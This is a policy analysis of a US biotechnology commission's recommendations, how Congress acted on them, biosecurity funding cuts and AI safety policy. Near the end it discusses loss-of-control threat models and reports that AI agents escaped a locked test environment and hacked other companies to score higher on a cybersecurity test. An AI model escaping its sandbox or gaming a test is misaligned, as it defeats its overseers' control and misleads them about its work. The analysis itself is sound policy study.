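| Disclosure of supply chain weaknesses (2.5a) | Introduced | House amendment 845 |
| Web of Biological Data (4.1a) | Introduced | H.R. 9307, S. 4770 |
| Keeping bulk data from China (4.2a) | Introduced | H.R. 2286 and others |
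| Safe and secure research (4.4a) | Introduced | S. 3741, in part |
| Three workforce measures | Introduced, at least in part | H.R. 8930, H.R. 8938 |
| Centers for Biotechnology (4.3a) | Apparently not taken up | |
| State Department technology fund | Apparently not taken up | |

Some of these judgments are close. In October 2026 the Commission issued a statement on a new outbound investment rule. The rule includes biotechnology, which the December 2025 law did not list. If it requires investors to report their deals, the Commission has most of what it wanted. The State Department item could also move up, because legislators introduced two bills on biotechnology diplomacy in July 2026.

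Grouping the recommendations by purpose shows where Congress has acted:

| Purpose | "Musts" | In law, at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| Defense chapter | 3 | 3 |
| Other measures aimed at China | 3 | 1 |
| Competitiveness and workforce | 11 | 0 |
| Safety | 1 | 0 |

Safety has fared worse than defense but no worse than most of the competitiveness program. Only one item concerns safety, and 14 of the 18 items overall are not yet law, so the safety item's failure to pass so far is almost no evidence of how Congress regards safety.

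The defense result is harder to attribute to chance. If the four items that became law had been chosen at random, the probability that all three defense items would be among them would be about 1 in 200. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because Congress passed the defense items in a single package. Still, the result is consistent with what the legislators say about committees.

### Why safety is still waiting

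Committee jurisdiction best explains which recommendations became law. Ethical principles for soldiers are partly a safety measure, and they passed quickly because the armed services committees could handle them. The Senate committee has also been willing to regulate the biological risks of AI, as long as it can do so through Pentagon purchasing. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would fall outside the armed services committees' jurisdiction.

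Cost may help explain which recommendations became law, but it can't explain much by itself. Two of the more expensive ones, the safety recommendation and the Independence Investment Fund, have not yet become law, but neither has the proposed rule requiring public companies to disclose weak points in their supply chains, which would cost the government very little. Time is not a sufficient explanation either, because the National Biotechnology Initiative Act has been before Congress since April 2025 and hasn't passed.

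The White House's screening rules may have made a law seem less urgent, even though they don't cover privately funded buyers. Creating a regulator is also harder than asking an existing department for a strategy, because companies and laboratories have reason to care about the details and several agencies would lose authority.

None of the 13 amendments to the House defense bill would carry out 4.4a, and jurisdiction doesn't fully explain the omission. The amendments include programs to sequence organisms in national parks and to teach biotechnology in high schools, which are no closer to a defense committee's work than gene synthesis screening is. The sponsors may have given safety a lower priority or left it to those already working on screening bills, but the list of amendments alone doesn't show which.

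Legislators have discussed the subject in several hearings, mostly emphasizing competition. *Biotechnology Hearing Highlights the Future* (Kuo, 2025) describes an October 2025 hearing by the Senate health committee on keeping the country's lead and reducing regulatory uncertainty. According to MassBio's *CEO Innovation Policy Update* (2026), Rozo told a Senate panel in August 2026 that multinational companies had signed more than 150 licensing deals with Chinese biotechnology firms in the previous year, worth over $135 billion. She recommended about $1 billion in strategic capital, close to the Commission's figure for its investment fund.

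A House Science subcommittee held a hearing on biotechnology and biosecurity on September 16, 2026 (House Science Committee, *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity*). Gronvall, who has called for broader screening, was one of three witnesses.

Bills still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce them, but they will have to do so without the Commission's staff.

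### The Commission's final months

The eighteen months allowed by section 1091 ran out on October 8, 2026, and the Commission published its fertilizer paper a week later. Its executive director, Caitlin Frazer, wrote in the September newsletter that the Commission's statutory authority expires on December 31, 2026, which is later than section 1091 seems to allow. A 2024 bill would have extended the authority to December 21, but Congress did not enact it. The December 31 date must therefore rest on another law or on a different reading of section 1091, and the Commission doesn't say which.

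The Commission has published nine papers since the final report, not counting newsletters, draft bills and its review of 2025:

| Date | Subject |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | The future of science |
| December 2025 | Competition between the United States and China |
| January 2026 | The future of biotechnology regulation |
| February 2026 | Biotechnology for critical minerals |
| June 2026 | Chinese and American action on the Commission's recommendations |
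| July 2026 | Rare diseases |
| September 2026 | Brain-computer interfaces |
| September 2026 | Supply chains for critical minerals |
| October 2026 | Fertilizer |

None of the nine papers is mainly about AI or biosecurity, though two touch on AI. The paper on science favors more automated research, and the one on brain-computer interfaces mentions using brain data to train AI models, alongside medical and military uses. In 2024, by contrast, the Commission published five papers on AIxBio and two on gene synthesis security. It may have considered that work finished after making its recommendations. But the evidence about what AI models can do in biology changed a great deal after April 2025, and the Commission has not published a new assessment.

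## What the national-security framing does to biosecurity

The Commission's late papers leave out biosecurity, which fits the commissioners' framing of biotechnology as a contest between states. International relations scholars have a theory about how such framing affects an issue.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that they were more interested in "securitization," the process by which people come to see something as an urgent matter of survival, than in which dangers are real. Stritzel (2007) quotes a later definition by Buzan and Wæver, in which a political community agrees that something it values faces an existential threat and that this calls for "urgent and exceptional measures." Securitization requires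 this agreement, so it fails if a leader raises the alarm but convinces nobody.

According to E-IR's textbook chapter *Securitisation Theory*, the speaker in such alarms usually describes a grave threat, warns of a point of no return and offers a way out, often a military one. The executive summary of the Commission's final report follows this pattern. The Commission warns that China is close to dominating biotechnology, that the United States may "never recover" from falling behind, and that the country must either accept defeat or act swiftly. Following the pattern doesn't make the warning false, since a doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking before it is too late follows it too.

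Treating an issue as a security matter usually brings it more attention and money and lets officials act faster. But fewer people make the decisions, and remedies that look like defense can crowd out others. Wæver preferred "desecuritization," a return to ordinary politics. E-IR's *Conceptualizing Security* notes that this preference depends on securitization theory's account of how security works, which other scholars doubt. It is therefore better to examine what happened in a particular case than to assume that the label does harm.

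Congress's response to the Commission was much milder than the theory's standard examples, such as the detention camp at Guantanamo Bay. Legislators passed parts of the program by ordinary votes. But the armed services committees handled most of what passed, so a fairly small group of legislators chose which proposals moved first. Any effect on biosecurity is likely to be a shift in which threats, remedies, spending and partner countries people emphasize.

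### Which threats count

The final report opens with an imagined crisis in which researchers in Shanghai discover a drug that practically ends cancer, Americans come to depend on it, and the Chinese government cuts off the supply during a standoff over Taiwan. The commissioners also ask what would happen if an adversary engineered pathogens and used them against the United States. In both cases the danger comes from a hostile government.

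The commission also addresses other dangers. One of its four principles covers misuse "whether deliberate or accidental," and the federal safety body it proposes would license the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. But it excludes biodefense as a whole from the report's scope. It treats food and energy security the same way, as related fields that biotechnology can only partly help.

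The commissioners say that better biological data, pilot factories and the large research programs would also help Americans make medicines against biological threats. That is plausible, since a factory that can switch products quickly would be valuable in a pandemic. But a pandemic response also requires detecting the outbreak, developing a vaccine and paying for the doses, and the commissioners leave most of that to others.

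The Commission refers readers to the Pentagon's first Biodefense Posture Review, from 2023, and to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private panel now based at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. In *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), the panel added AI to its list of technology priorities and called for investment in disease surveillance, the tracing of attacks, and the evaluation and safeguarding of AI models. This division of labor therefore produced, 15 months later, some of what the final report lacked. But unlike the Commission, which has four sitting legislators, the panel has none to introduce its proposals.

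Evidence supports the hostile-state view, including the State Department's findings about Russia and North Korea. Dependence on a rival for supplies can also make any outbreak worse, whatever its cause. Sobolik recalls in *Pathogen as Policy* that the United States relied on China for masks and gloves early in the COVID-19 pandemic. A country that made more of these at home would be better prepared for an attack, an accident or a natural outbreak.

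A government that looked mainly for hostile states would have missed most of the disease threats of 2026. The United States had a record-breaking measles outbreak and faced a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship, while an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo was on track to become the largest ever recorded, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. In the worst biological attack in recent American history, letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory, not a foreign state.

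The national-security framing can also treat accidents as a matter of rivalry between states. Robert Kadlec, now a senior Pentagon official, has argued that COVID-19 escaped from a Chinese laboratory. A reading list from Livermore's Center for Global Security Research summarizes his view that this should count as a "state-linked biosafety and accountability risk" (CGSR 2026). The origin of the pandemic is still disputed. If Kadlec is right, the case supports both holding China responsible and making laboratories safer everywhere, including in the United States, but a framing built around rivalry makes it much easier to remember the first response than the second.

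AI makes the focus on states harder to defend. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and automated laboratories are making abilities once limited to state programs available to others. The Commission expects much the same change and welcomes it as biotechnology's "ChatGPT moment." If biology becomes that easy, the number of people who could do harm will grow faster than the number of hostile governments.

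### Which remedies count

At least eight of the Commission's 49 recommendations would restrict, screen or expose dealings with China or other countries of concern, through measures such as export controls, investment rules and disclosure of foreign suppliers. None of the 49 is mainly about detecting outbreaks, developing a vaccine or stocking medicines. The Commission proposes purchase commitments mainly to give biotechnology companies steadier demand, though the health department could use them to buy vaccines.

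Sam Weiss Evans, who worked on the Commission's staff, describes how policy tools limit what officials notice in the Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026). Evans calls this the "streetlight effect," after the habit of searching where the light is best. Officials who run export controls see only dangers that someone could export. Scientists who don't work with a pathogen on the government's control list may assume that their research raises no security concerns. According to the paper, US policy on the Biological Weapons Convention concentrates on states that want weapons, so it doesn't cover civilian research with possible harmful uses.

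Evans defends the Commission's proposed safety body, which would look for these neglected dangers. But the argument also applies to much of the rest of the final report. Trade and investment controls apply to transactions with foreigners, so they don't cover a careless experiment at an American university or the misuse of an AI model within the United States. If Congress passes the controls without the safety body, it will strengthen the tools that already get the most attention.

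A security argument can support remedies other than factories and trade controls. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also write about deterrence, American leadership and dependence on China, but they organize their plan around surviving an outbreak of any origin.

| Need | The Commission's final report | *Deterrence by Resilience* |
|---|---|---|
| Testing AI models | No requirement | Mandatory biosecurity tests before release, then monitoring and incident reports |
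| Detecting outbreaks | No recommendation mainly about it | A nationwide system using wastewater and genetic sequencing, with its own trust fund |
| Tracing the source | More resources for intelligence on adversaries | A standing program to tell natural, accidental and deliberate events apart |
| Vaccines and treatments | General support for research and manufacturing | Emergency clinical trials and reserve capacity at private companies |
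| Laboratory rules | Licenses for high-containment laboratories | Rules for all laboratories, including cloud laboratories, according to risk |
| Dependence on China | Supplier ban, disclosure and domestic manufacturing | Domestic and allied manufacturing, with a law modeled on the CHIPS Act |

The Harvard plan's central idea is that an enemy has less reason to attack a country that can detect an outbreak early, treat people quickly and recover. The plan distinguishes this kind of resilience from deterrence by denial, which it describes as increasingly insufficient, but the two overlap a good deal, because both work by convincing an attacker that the attack won't achieve much.

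The better argument for resilience is that it would save lives even where deterrence doesn't work. A terrorist who wants to kill as many people as possible may not care how fast the country recovers, and a natural virus can't be deterred. Wastewater monitoring and fast clinical trials would help in both cases.

The plan's own weakness is its size. *Deterrence by Resilience* recommends new regulation, a new national institute, several funding programs and a manufacturing law all at once. Treating the risks as one connected system, as it recommends, makes sense scientifically but makes the plan harder to pass, because different committees in Congress would have to agree to each part. The Commission's experience suggests that legislators would adopt only the parts that fit the defense bill.

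### Why biosecurity groups accept the framing

The Federation of American Scientists endorsed the final report two days after it came out. Its specialists praised the Commission for addressing weak coordination, the difficulty of turning inventions into products, and shortages of trained workers. In the federation's statement, Yong-Bee Lim, who worked there on global risks, hoped to realize the technology's promise "while reducing the risks of misuse." In 2024, the federation had wanted public safety to come first. It probably supported the report for practical reasons, since the safety recommendation was more likely to pass as part of a popular program than alone.

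The Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity program goes further and argues that weak biosecurity is itself a competitive risk. NTI says that scattered rules burden companies and still let dangers through, and that a catastrophe could cost trillions of dollars. It adds that American companies often order DNA from overseas suppliers with few safeguards, which can expose valuable designs to theft. A trustworthy domestic supplier would protect both the public and the customer's intellectual property.

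The argument that biosecurity helps the industry compete is a good one for the measures it covers. Clear rules and careful suppliers help honest companies, and a serious accident could turn the public against the whole industry. But safety and competitiveness sometimes conflict. A limit on publishing data about dangerous viruses may slow American scientists without giving any company an advantage. Legislators who accept biosecurity only because it helps the industry compete have no reason to accept that limit.

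The groups' choice has brought them a Senate bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which is the closest Senate bill to the Commission's safety recommendation. It would require the White House to find gaps in the current rules and plan how to consolidate them. Evans calls this the first legislative step toward the Commission's proposal, but the bill hasn't passed, and a plan to consolidate agencies wouldn't create a new one.

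### Money and staff since April 2025

If a security label reliably brought resources, biosecurity should have gained them after the final report. Mostly it lost them.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| White House staff on biological security | About 30 at the end of the Biden administration | At times, nobody working only on biosecurity |
| White House pandemic office | 15 staff at its peak in 2024 | None from mid-2025, one in July 2026 |
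| NIH workforce | 21,000 in 2024 | Almost 20% gone by February 2026 |
| Federal biosecurity advisory board | 25 voting seats | 5 filled in February 2026 |
| Health department's preparedness agency | About $3.7 billion for 2026 | $3.3 billion requested for 2027 |

The first figure comes from former officials who spoke to The Washington Post, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*. It may overlap with the second. Everyone in the pandemic office had left by the end of June 2025, according to Think Global Health, although the law requires the White House to maintain the office. The advisory board, which reviews policy on dangerous research, had not met since November 2024, Infection Control Today (2026) reports. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* lists the post of coordinator for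 global health security as vacant.

Research priorities changed too. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of NIH, spends about a third of its $6.6 billion budget on emerging diseases and biodefense. In early 2026, staff were told to remove the words "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from its web pages, according to Scientific American's *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'*. The institute's leaders want more work on allergies, autoimmune disorders and infections that are common now. They argue that its earlier research did not prevent COVID-19 or spare Americans some of the highest death rates in the developed world.

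These cuts hit programs labeled "biodefense," even though the word already suggests national security. Security agencies lost specialists as well, so the cuts weren't simply a shift of money from health to defense. War on the Rocks lists a Homeland Security office, an intelligence center and an FBI directorate among the bodies that the Trump administration moved to shrink or close, all of which dealt with biological and other unconventional weapons.

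The Commission didn't cause the losses, many of which came early in the administration from a general effort to cut federal staff and from anger over the government's handling of COVID-19. But its framing didn't prevent them either. The commissioners had told Congress that biotechnology was vital to national security while describing biodefense as a subject for others to address, so an official could agree with the whole report and still cut pandemic research.

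The administration's defenders describe the changes as reorganization. A White House spokesperson told NOTUS that three policy councils were handling pandemic preparedness together. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* accepts part of this argument, because a separate pandemic office had divided related work, and moving its functions into the National Security Council brought that work together. But the council also lost staff, which limits the benefit of reorganizing, and the article calls for more people and for the national security adviser to take charge.

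In the Washington Examiner, supporters praised the administration for making the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) the backbone of biodefense and for encouraging domestic production. The president's proposed budget doesn't match that praise very well. It would cut ASPR's funding by $355 million, or about a tenth, according to the agency's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*. It would also cut NIH by 13% while requesting $1.5 trillion for defense, according to Duke University's *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request*. Congress can reject these proposals, so they are better evidence of the administration's priorities than of what agencies will receive.

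The government's own specialists asked for far more. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that in July 2026, federal health agencies estimated they needed $53.5 billion over three years to prepare for emergencies, against $20 billion if funding stayed flat. For 2027 alone, ASPR wanted $15.8 billion to develop medical products and maintain the national stockpile. The president requested about a fifth of that for the whole agency. The difference is too large to be explained by agencies' usual tendency to aim high in such estimates.

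Biosecurity regained attention in 2026, and fear of AI seems to have contributed more than fear of Chinese industry. The White House restaffed the pandemic office with one official during the Ebola outbreak and brought a biosecurity specialist back to the National Security Council. OpenAI briefed the White House and several agencies on biological risks, The Jerusalem Post reports, and the administration began a new initiative involving its cybersecurity office and a senior health official. New policies on dangerous research and DNA screening followed in July and November. Participants at a CGSR workshop said the combination of AI and biology had moved from a "boutique issue" to "center stage" in two years.

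The Pentagon has been more active. Tune's *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout* (2026) reports that Kadlec, who runs the Pentagon's chemical and biological defense policy, spoke to more than 100 senior leaders in March 2026 at the launch of a framework for deterring biological weapons. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Biodeterrence in an Era of Convergent Threats* describes the aim as combining biodefense, signals to adversaries and resilience. The military can fund useful vaccines and sensors, but it can't replace the local health departments that would have to find patients and give them doses. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), a former White House expert says officials have "kneecapped themselves" by losing the people who could make a policy last.

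### What happened after 2001

The United States has treated biology as a security issue before. After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, Congress greatly increased spending on biodefense. In 2004 it created Project BioShield, with $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and drugs against biological and other unconventional weapons. This is the clearest evidence that a security framing can bring in money, but it also shows how that money can be spent badly.

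BioWatch, a program from that period, detects pathogens in the air. Two decades later, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense called BioWatch's technology ineffectual and asked Congress to replace it, according to Axios' *Report urges sustained U.S. biodefense buildup* (2024). Installing detectors in major cities is an obvious response to a frightening attack, but a weak program can then easily survive because removing the detectors looks like weakening the country's defenses.

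More research on dangerous pathogens also creates more chances for accidents. In 2015, laboratories that work with the most tightly controlled pathogens and toxins reported 233 potential worker exposures or releases beyond the main safety barriers, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. There were 291 such laboratories. Most reports don't mean that anyone became ill, and careful reporting is a good sign. Still, the anthrax letters had already shown that a biodefense laboratory could be the source of an attack.

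In 2005 more than 700 microbiologists signed an open letter to the director of NIH, complaining that the new emphasis on microbes that could be used as weapons had drawn support away from research on those that made many more people ill. NIH disagreed, saying the biodefense money was largely an addition to its budget.

Preparing for threats did bring benefits when the work could be used against many diseases. Nahid Bhadelia of Boston University told Nature that research the infectious disease institute had funded in anticipation of future outbreaks helped scientists develop COVID-19 vaccines in record time. When mpox spread in 2022, the United States had a suitable vaccine because it had paid for a safer smallpox vaccine to defend against a bioterrorist attack that never came.

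The post-2001 programs were meant to protect against disease, so they paid for vaccines, stockpiles and research on pathogens. The Commission is concerned with losing an industry to China, and it recommends factories, data and trade controls. Both are national-security framings, but only the first leads naturally to pandemic preparedness. A legislator who wants the Commission's framing to help with biosecurity has to add that purpose deliberately, for example by requiring federally supported plants to keep some capacity ready for making vaccines.

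Biodefense funding that is prompted by a scare can be cut when the fear fades. Axios says biodefense programs suffer from the "whiplash" of different administrations' priorities, and the cuts of 2025 are an extreme case. In *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats*, Friedrichs presents the work of a bipartisan group at CSIS that wants to reverse the decline of American biodefense and plan for natural, accidental and deliberate threats together. A system that also handles ordinary outbreaks is easier to justify in years without a scare, because people can see it being used.

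### Working with China

The Commission says the United States should work with China "where prudent" on biosafety and biosecurity standards. There is no clear public sign that the two governments have begun such work since April 2025. Their closest contact has been on AI. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that after a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reported the agreement.

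That could become a way to discuss biological misuse. According to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), the Chinese government's account of the talks says that the countries can jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, but this is a general promise. On the day the leaders met, NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* described a "leadership vacuum" on AI and bioweapons and urged them to start filling it, which suggests that little had happened before then.

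Rival countries can still cooperate on biosecurity. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend measures to reduce American dependence on Chinese drugs, but they also recommend a structured dialogue with China on the spread of AI-enabled biotechnology, modeled on talks about nuclear terrorism. Neither government wants a terrorist to release a virus, so they could discuss that danger without first settling their trade disputes.

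The Commission's program would make some kinds of cooperation harder, but not others. Its data controls cover information that could identify people, so they wouldn't stop American and Chinese scientists from sharing the genetic sequence of a new virus. Export controls are more likely to hinder cooperation because they raise an old dispute under the Biological Weapons Convention. Some member states want easier access to biological materials, technology and expertise for peaceful purposes, while others want to keep their right to restrict transfers that might help someone make weapons.

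That dispute was still unresolved when a working group on strengthening the convention met in August 2026, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegates had made progress on a process for reviewing new science and technology, but had only five negotiating days left to finish their recommendations for a 2027 review conference. The disagreement is much older than the Commission, so the Commission's report can't be the cause of the slow progress. But a US policy of openly slowing China's biotechnology gives other countries a reason to suspect that safety controls are really trade barriers.

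The convention's members also have to decide how broadly to define the problem. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, a commentary for the UN's disarmament research institute, Khotcholava (2026) argues that new measures should cover AI-enabled risks and threats to agriculture and equipment as well as to people. The Commission worries about some of the same things, including microbes that could weaken bridges. An agreement on how to investigate such incidents would help both countries, since each might otherwise suspect the other of an attack.

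Gene synthesis would be a practical subject for a first agreement. American screening rules bind federally funded buyers, but they can't bind a supplier in Shenzhen that sells to a customer in a third country. Competition will not make Chinese suppliers check their orders, though Evans may be right that cheap ones threaten American intellectual property. If both governments required suppliers to screen for the same dangerous sequences, a buyer refused in one country would have a harder time ordering from the other.

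## What the national-security framing does to AI safety

The Commission discusses AI safety policy in only one passage of its final report, in the chapter proposing a new biosafety and biosecurity body. It criticizes the government's tools, starting with the moratorium, as "blunt and reactive." It recalls that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, many industry leaders demanded a pause on large AI experiments in an open letter that warned of "profound risks to society and humanity." The Commission then complains that the government took a year to create the AI Safety Institute, and that this delay lowered confidence in government oversight.

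The commissioners wanted the institute sooner, so they are not hostile to AI safety. But they value it mainly because it helps innovation continue. They treat a halt as harmful, and they hope better safety rules will give American industry and academia the confidence to "out-innovate the world."

The letter is a poor example of the harm a halt can do. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published it in March 2023 to ask laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading companies carried on, so nobody lost six months. The Commission also doesn't mention what a pause might have prevented, including the danger raised in the letter that humanity could lose control of its civilization.

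The commissioners object specifically to innovators having to slow down "unexpectedly." A slowdown that developers knew about in advance would avoid much of this objection, which matters for the proposals AI companies made in 2026.

### A safety institute with three names

Federal AI policy has followed a similar logic since early 2025, although there is no sign that the Commission caused it. The AI Safety Institute was a small part of NIST that tested models from companies that took part voluntarily. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to focus on demonstrable dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries. National security was now most of the center's job, although Lutnick also complained that people had used it as a cover for regulation.

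A month later, the White House published its AI Action Plan under the title "Winning the Race." Its main biosecurity measures would require institutions with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and have suppliers share information about suspicious customers. The center would work with national security agencies to keep tests of AI models up to date. On AI models, the plan went further than the Commission because it gave a particular office the job of testing them.

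The plan also covered more than rivals and terrorists. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, a short summary in a database of AI policies, lists interpretability among the plan's research priorities. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, and it could help developers notice a system that is pursuing the wrong goal. This fits the Commission's view of safety, since such research doesn't require anyone to stop work.

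The center has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Commission wanted an average of $208 million a year for its biosafety and biosecurity body. One director of the center lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. The center has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and its officials now report informally to a White House office.

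Some people think this closeness to the White House could bring the center more prominence and money. They have a reasonable case that a security label helps protect testing. The center survived a change to an administration that generally opposes AI regulation, probably in part because testing for weapons risks is easier to defend than "safety" in general. The Senate committee that wants the Pentagon to check the biological risks of the AI models it buys is also using defense policy to support testing.

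So far, though, the national-security label has done more to preserve the testing than to fund it. Critics also fear that officials could change or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Secrecy is already a problem. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had finalized a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it. Keeping some biological results secret makes sense, because a detailed account of how a model failed might help an attacker. But outside scientists can't check a test whose method they haven't seen, and customers can't use its results to choose a safer product.

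### Which dangers count

People who see AI mainly as a national-security issue readily recognize dangers that involve an enemy. A terrorist might use a model to make a pathogen, or a rival government might steal the model. The danger that a system will act against its makers' intentions is harder for them to recognize, because it may involve no enemy.

Eric Schmidt, one of the commissioners, nevertheless co-wrote a security strategy that includes this danger, published in March 2025, a month before the Commission's final report. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) discusses AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

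| Danger | The Commission's final report | *Superintelligence Strategy* |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses AI to make a pathogen | Warnings about adversaries; screening of DNA orders | Safeguards in AI models; keeping advanced chips from terrorists |
| A rival obtains valuable technology | Controls on data, exports and investment | Protection of chips and of the trained models themselves |
| A rival gains a decisive lead | Speed up the United States and slow China down | Threats to sabotage any state's bid for dominance |
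| An AI system escapes human control | No recommendation | One of the three main threats |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways people could lose control of AI. Companies and armies could come to depend on AI so heavily that they could no longer switch it off. One person could deliberately release a dangerous system. AI systems could also take over AI research and improve their successors faster than people could check them. Even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of development into a year. The paper calls loss of control "highly likely and the default" if developers let this process run at full speed with today's safeguards.

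"Superintelligence Strategy" treats AI safety as a security matter because one country's accident would endanger every other country. It proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state made a reckless attempt to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would threaten to sabotage the project, with methods ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. Each government would hold back because it expected the others to carry out that threat.

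"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects a voluntary moratorium because armies want some of the hazardous abilities that would trigger the pause, and because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret if neither could verify compliance. It also rejects having no rules, as well as a secret American project to build superintelligence first, which China could see from satellites and might attack. The argument against such a project is in tension with the Commission's wish to reach biotechnology's "ChatGPT moment" before China, though a lead in making drugs would frighten a rival much less than a lead in superintelligence.

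Deterrence by sabotage is risky because an attack on a data center could start a war. It also works only if rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one, and much of the difference lies in software they can't see. It would therefore do little about a careless company whose project looked harmless from abroad.

The paper also explains how rivalry can make the danger worse. During the Cold War, some people said "Better dead than Red," meaning that losing to the Soviet Union would be worse than risking nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race could similarly accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. A national-security framing can make officials more willing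 to take a risk even when it has made them aware of the danger.

Loss of control is relevant to biotechnology because scientists plan to let AI agents run whole investigations in automated laboratories. The Commission left it out, and could defend that choice by saying that Congress asked it about biotechnology. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Nobody had stolen the agents or asked them to attack anyone. An agent in charge of laboratory robots could cause a different sort of harm if it took a similar shortcut.

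In 2024, the Commission's staff proposed judging risk by the tool, the user's skill and the user's intent. Those criteria would miss the danger of a tool doing something its skilled, well-meaning user never wanted. The Center for Health Security's *AIxBio* offers a better starting point because it defines the worst dangers by their results, such as a new virus that could cause a pandemic. A test based on that definition could cover a terrorist, a careless scientist and an AI agent acting on its own.

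### When rivalry lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a simple mathematical model to examine when competitors will skimp on safety. Several teams race to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

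The teams also care who wins. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's skill, including its own. Each team's best choice, given what the others do, is

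s = μ / (n × e)

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. A little extra safety helps a team only if it wins, and its chance of winning is 1 in n. But the extra safety also makes winning less likely, by 1/μ for each unit, and losing to a rival costs the team e × s. The formula gives the point where the benefit equals the cost.

| Situation | μ | n | e | Safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
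| Two bitter rivals | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Two milder rivals | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| Five milder rivals | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Two bitter rivals, with wider differences in skill | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. Rivalry lowers safety when there are many teams, they dislike each other's success, and they can overtake each other by being careless, but not when differences in skill matter so much that cutting corners gains a team very little.

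The Commission's claim that the United States could "never catch up" implies that e is close to 1. If American officials believed this about AI, and Chinese officials believed the same about China, both would have reason to accept more danger. Evidence that a loser could recover would lower e and make caution easier. Whether early leads last therefore matters for safety as well as industrial policy.

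The model also gives the best argument for slowing a rival down. If every team knows every other team's skill, the leader can choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams, e. If it chose a higher level, the second-place team would do better by skimping on safety and overtaking it. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4. Export controls that doubled the lead to 0.4 would raise that to 0.8. But if the controls also made the countries more hostile and doubled e to 1, the safety level would stay at 0.4.

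Knowing who is ahead can increase the danger. For the two bitter rivals in the table, the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own skill or if both learn everything, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. Governments that publish rankings of countries in a technology can therefore add to the danger, though such rankings can also calm a government that wrongly thinks it is losing.

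Among other simplifications, the model assumes one race with one winner, while real companies release new AI systems repeatedly and can correct some mistakes. It also assumes that no law constrains the teams' choices. If a law required full safety from everyone, no team would fall behind by being careful, and the most skilled team would still win. Congress could impose such a law on American companies but not on Chinese ones, so its value would depend partly on how much of the race is between American companies.

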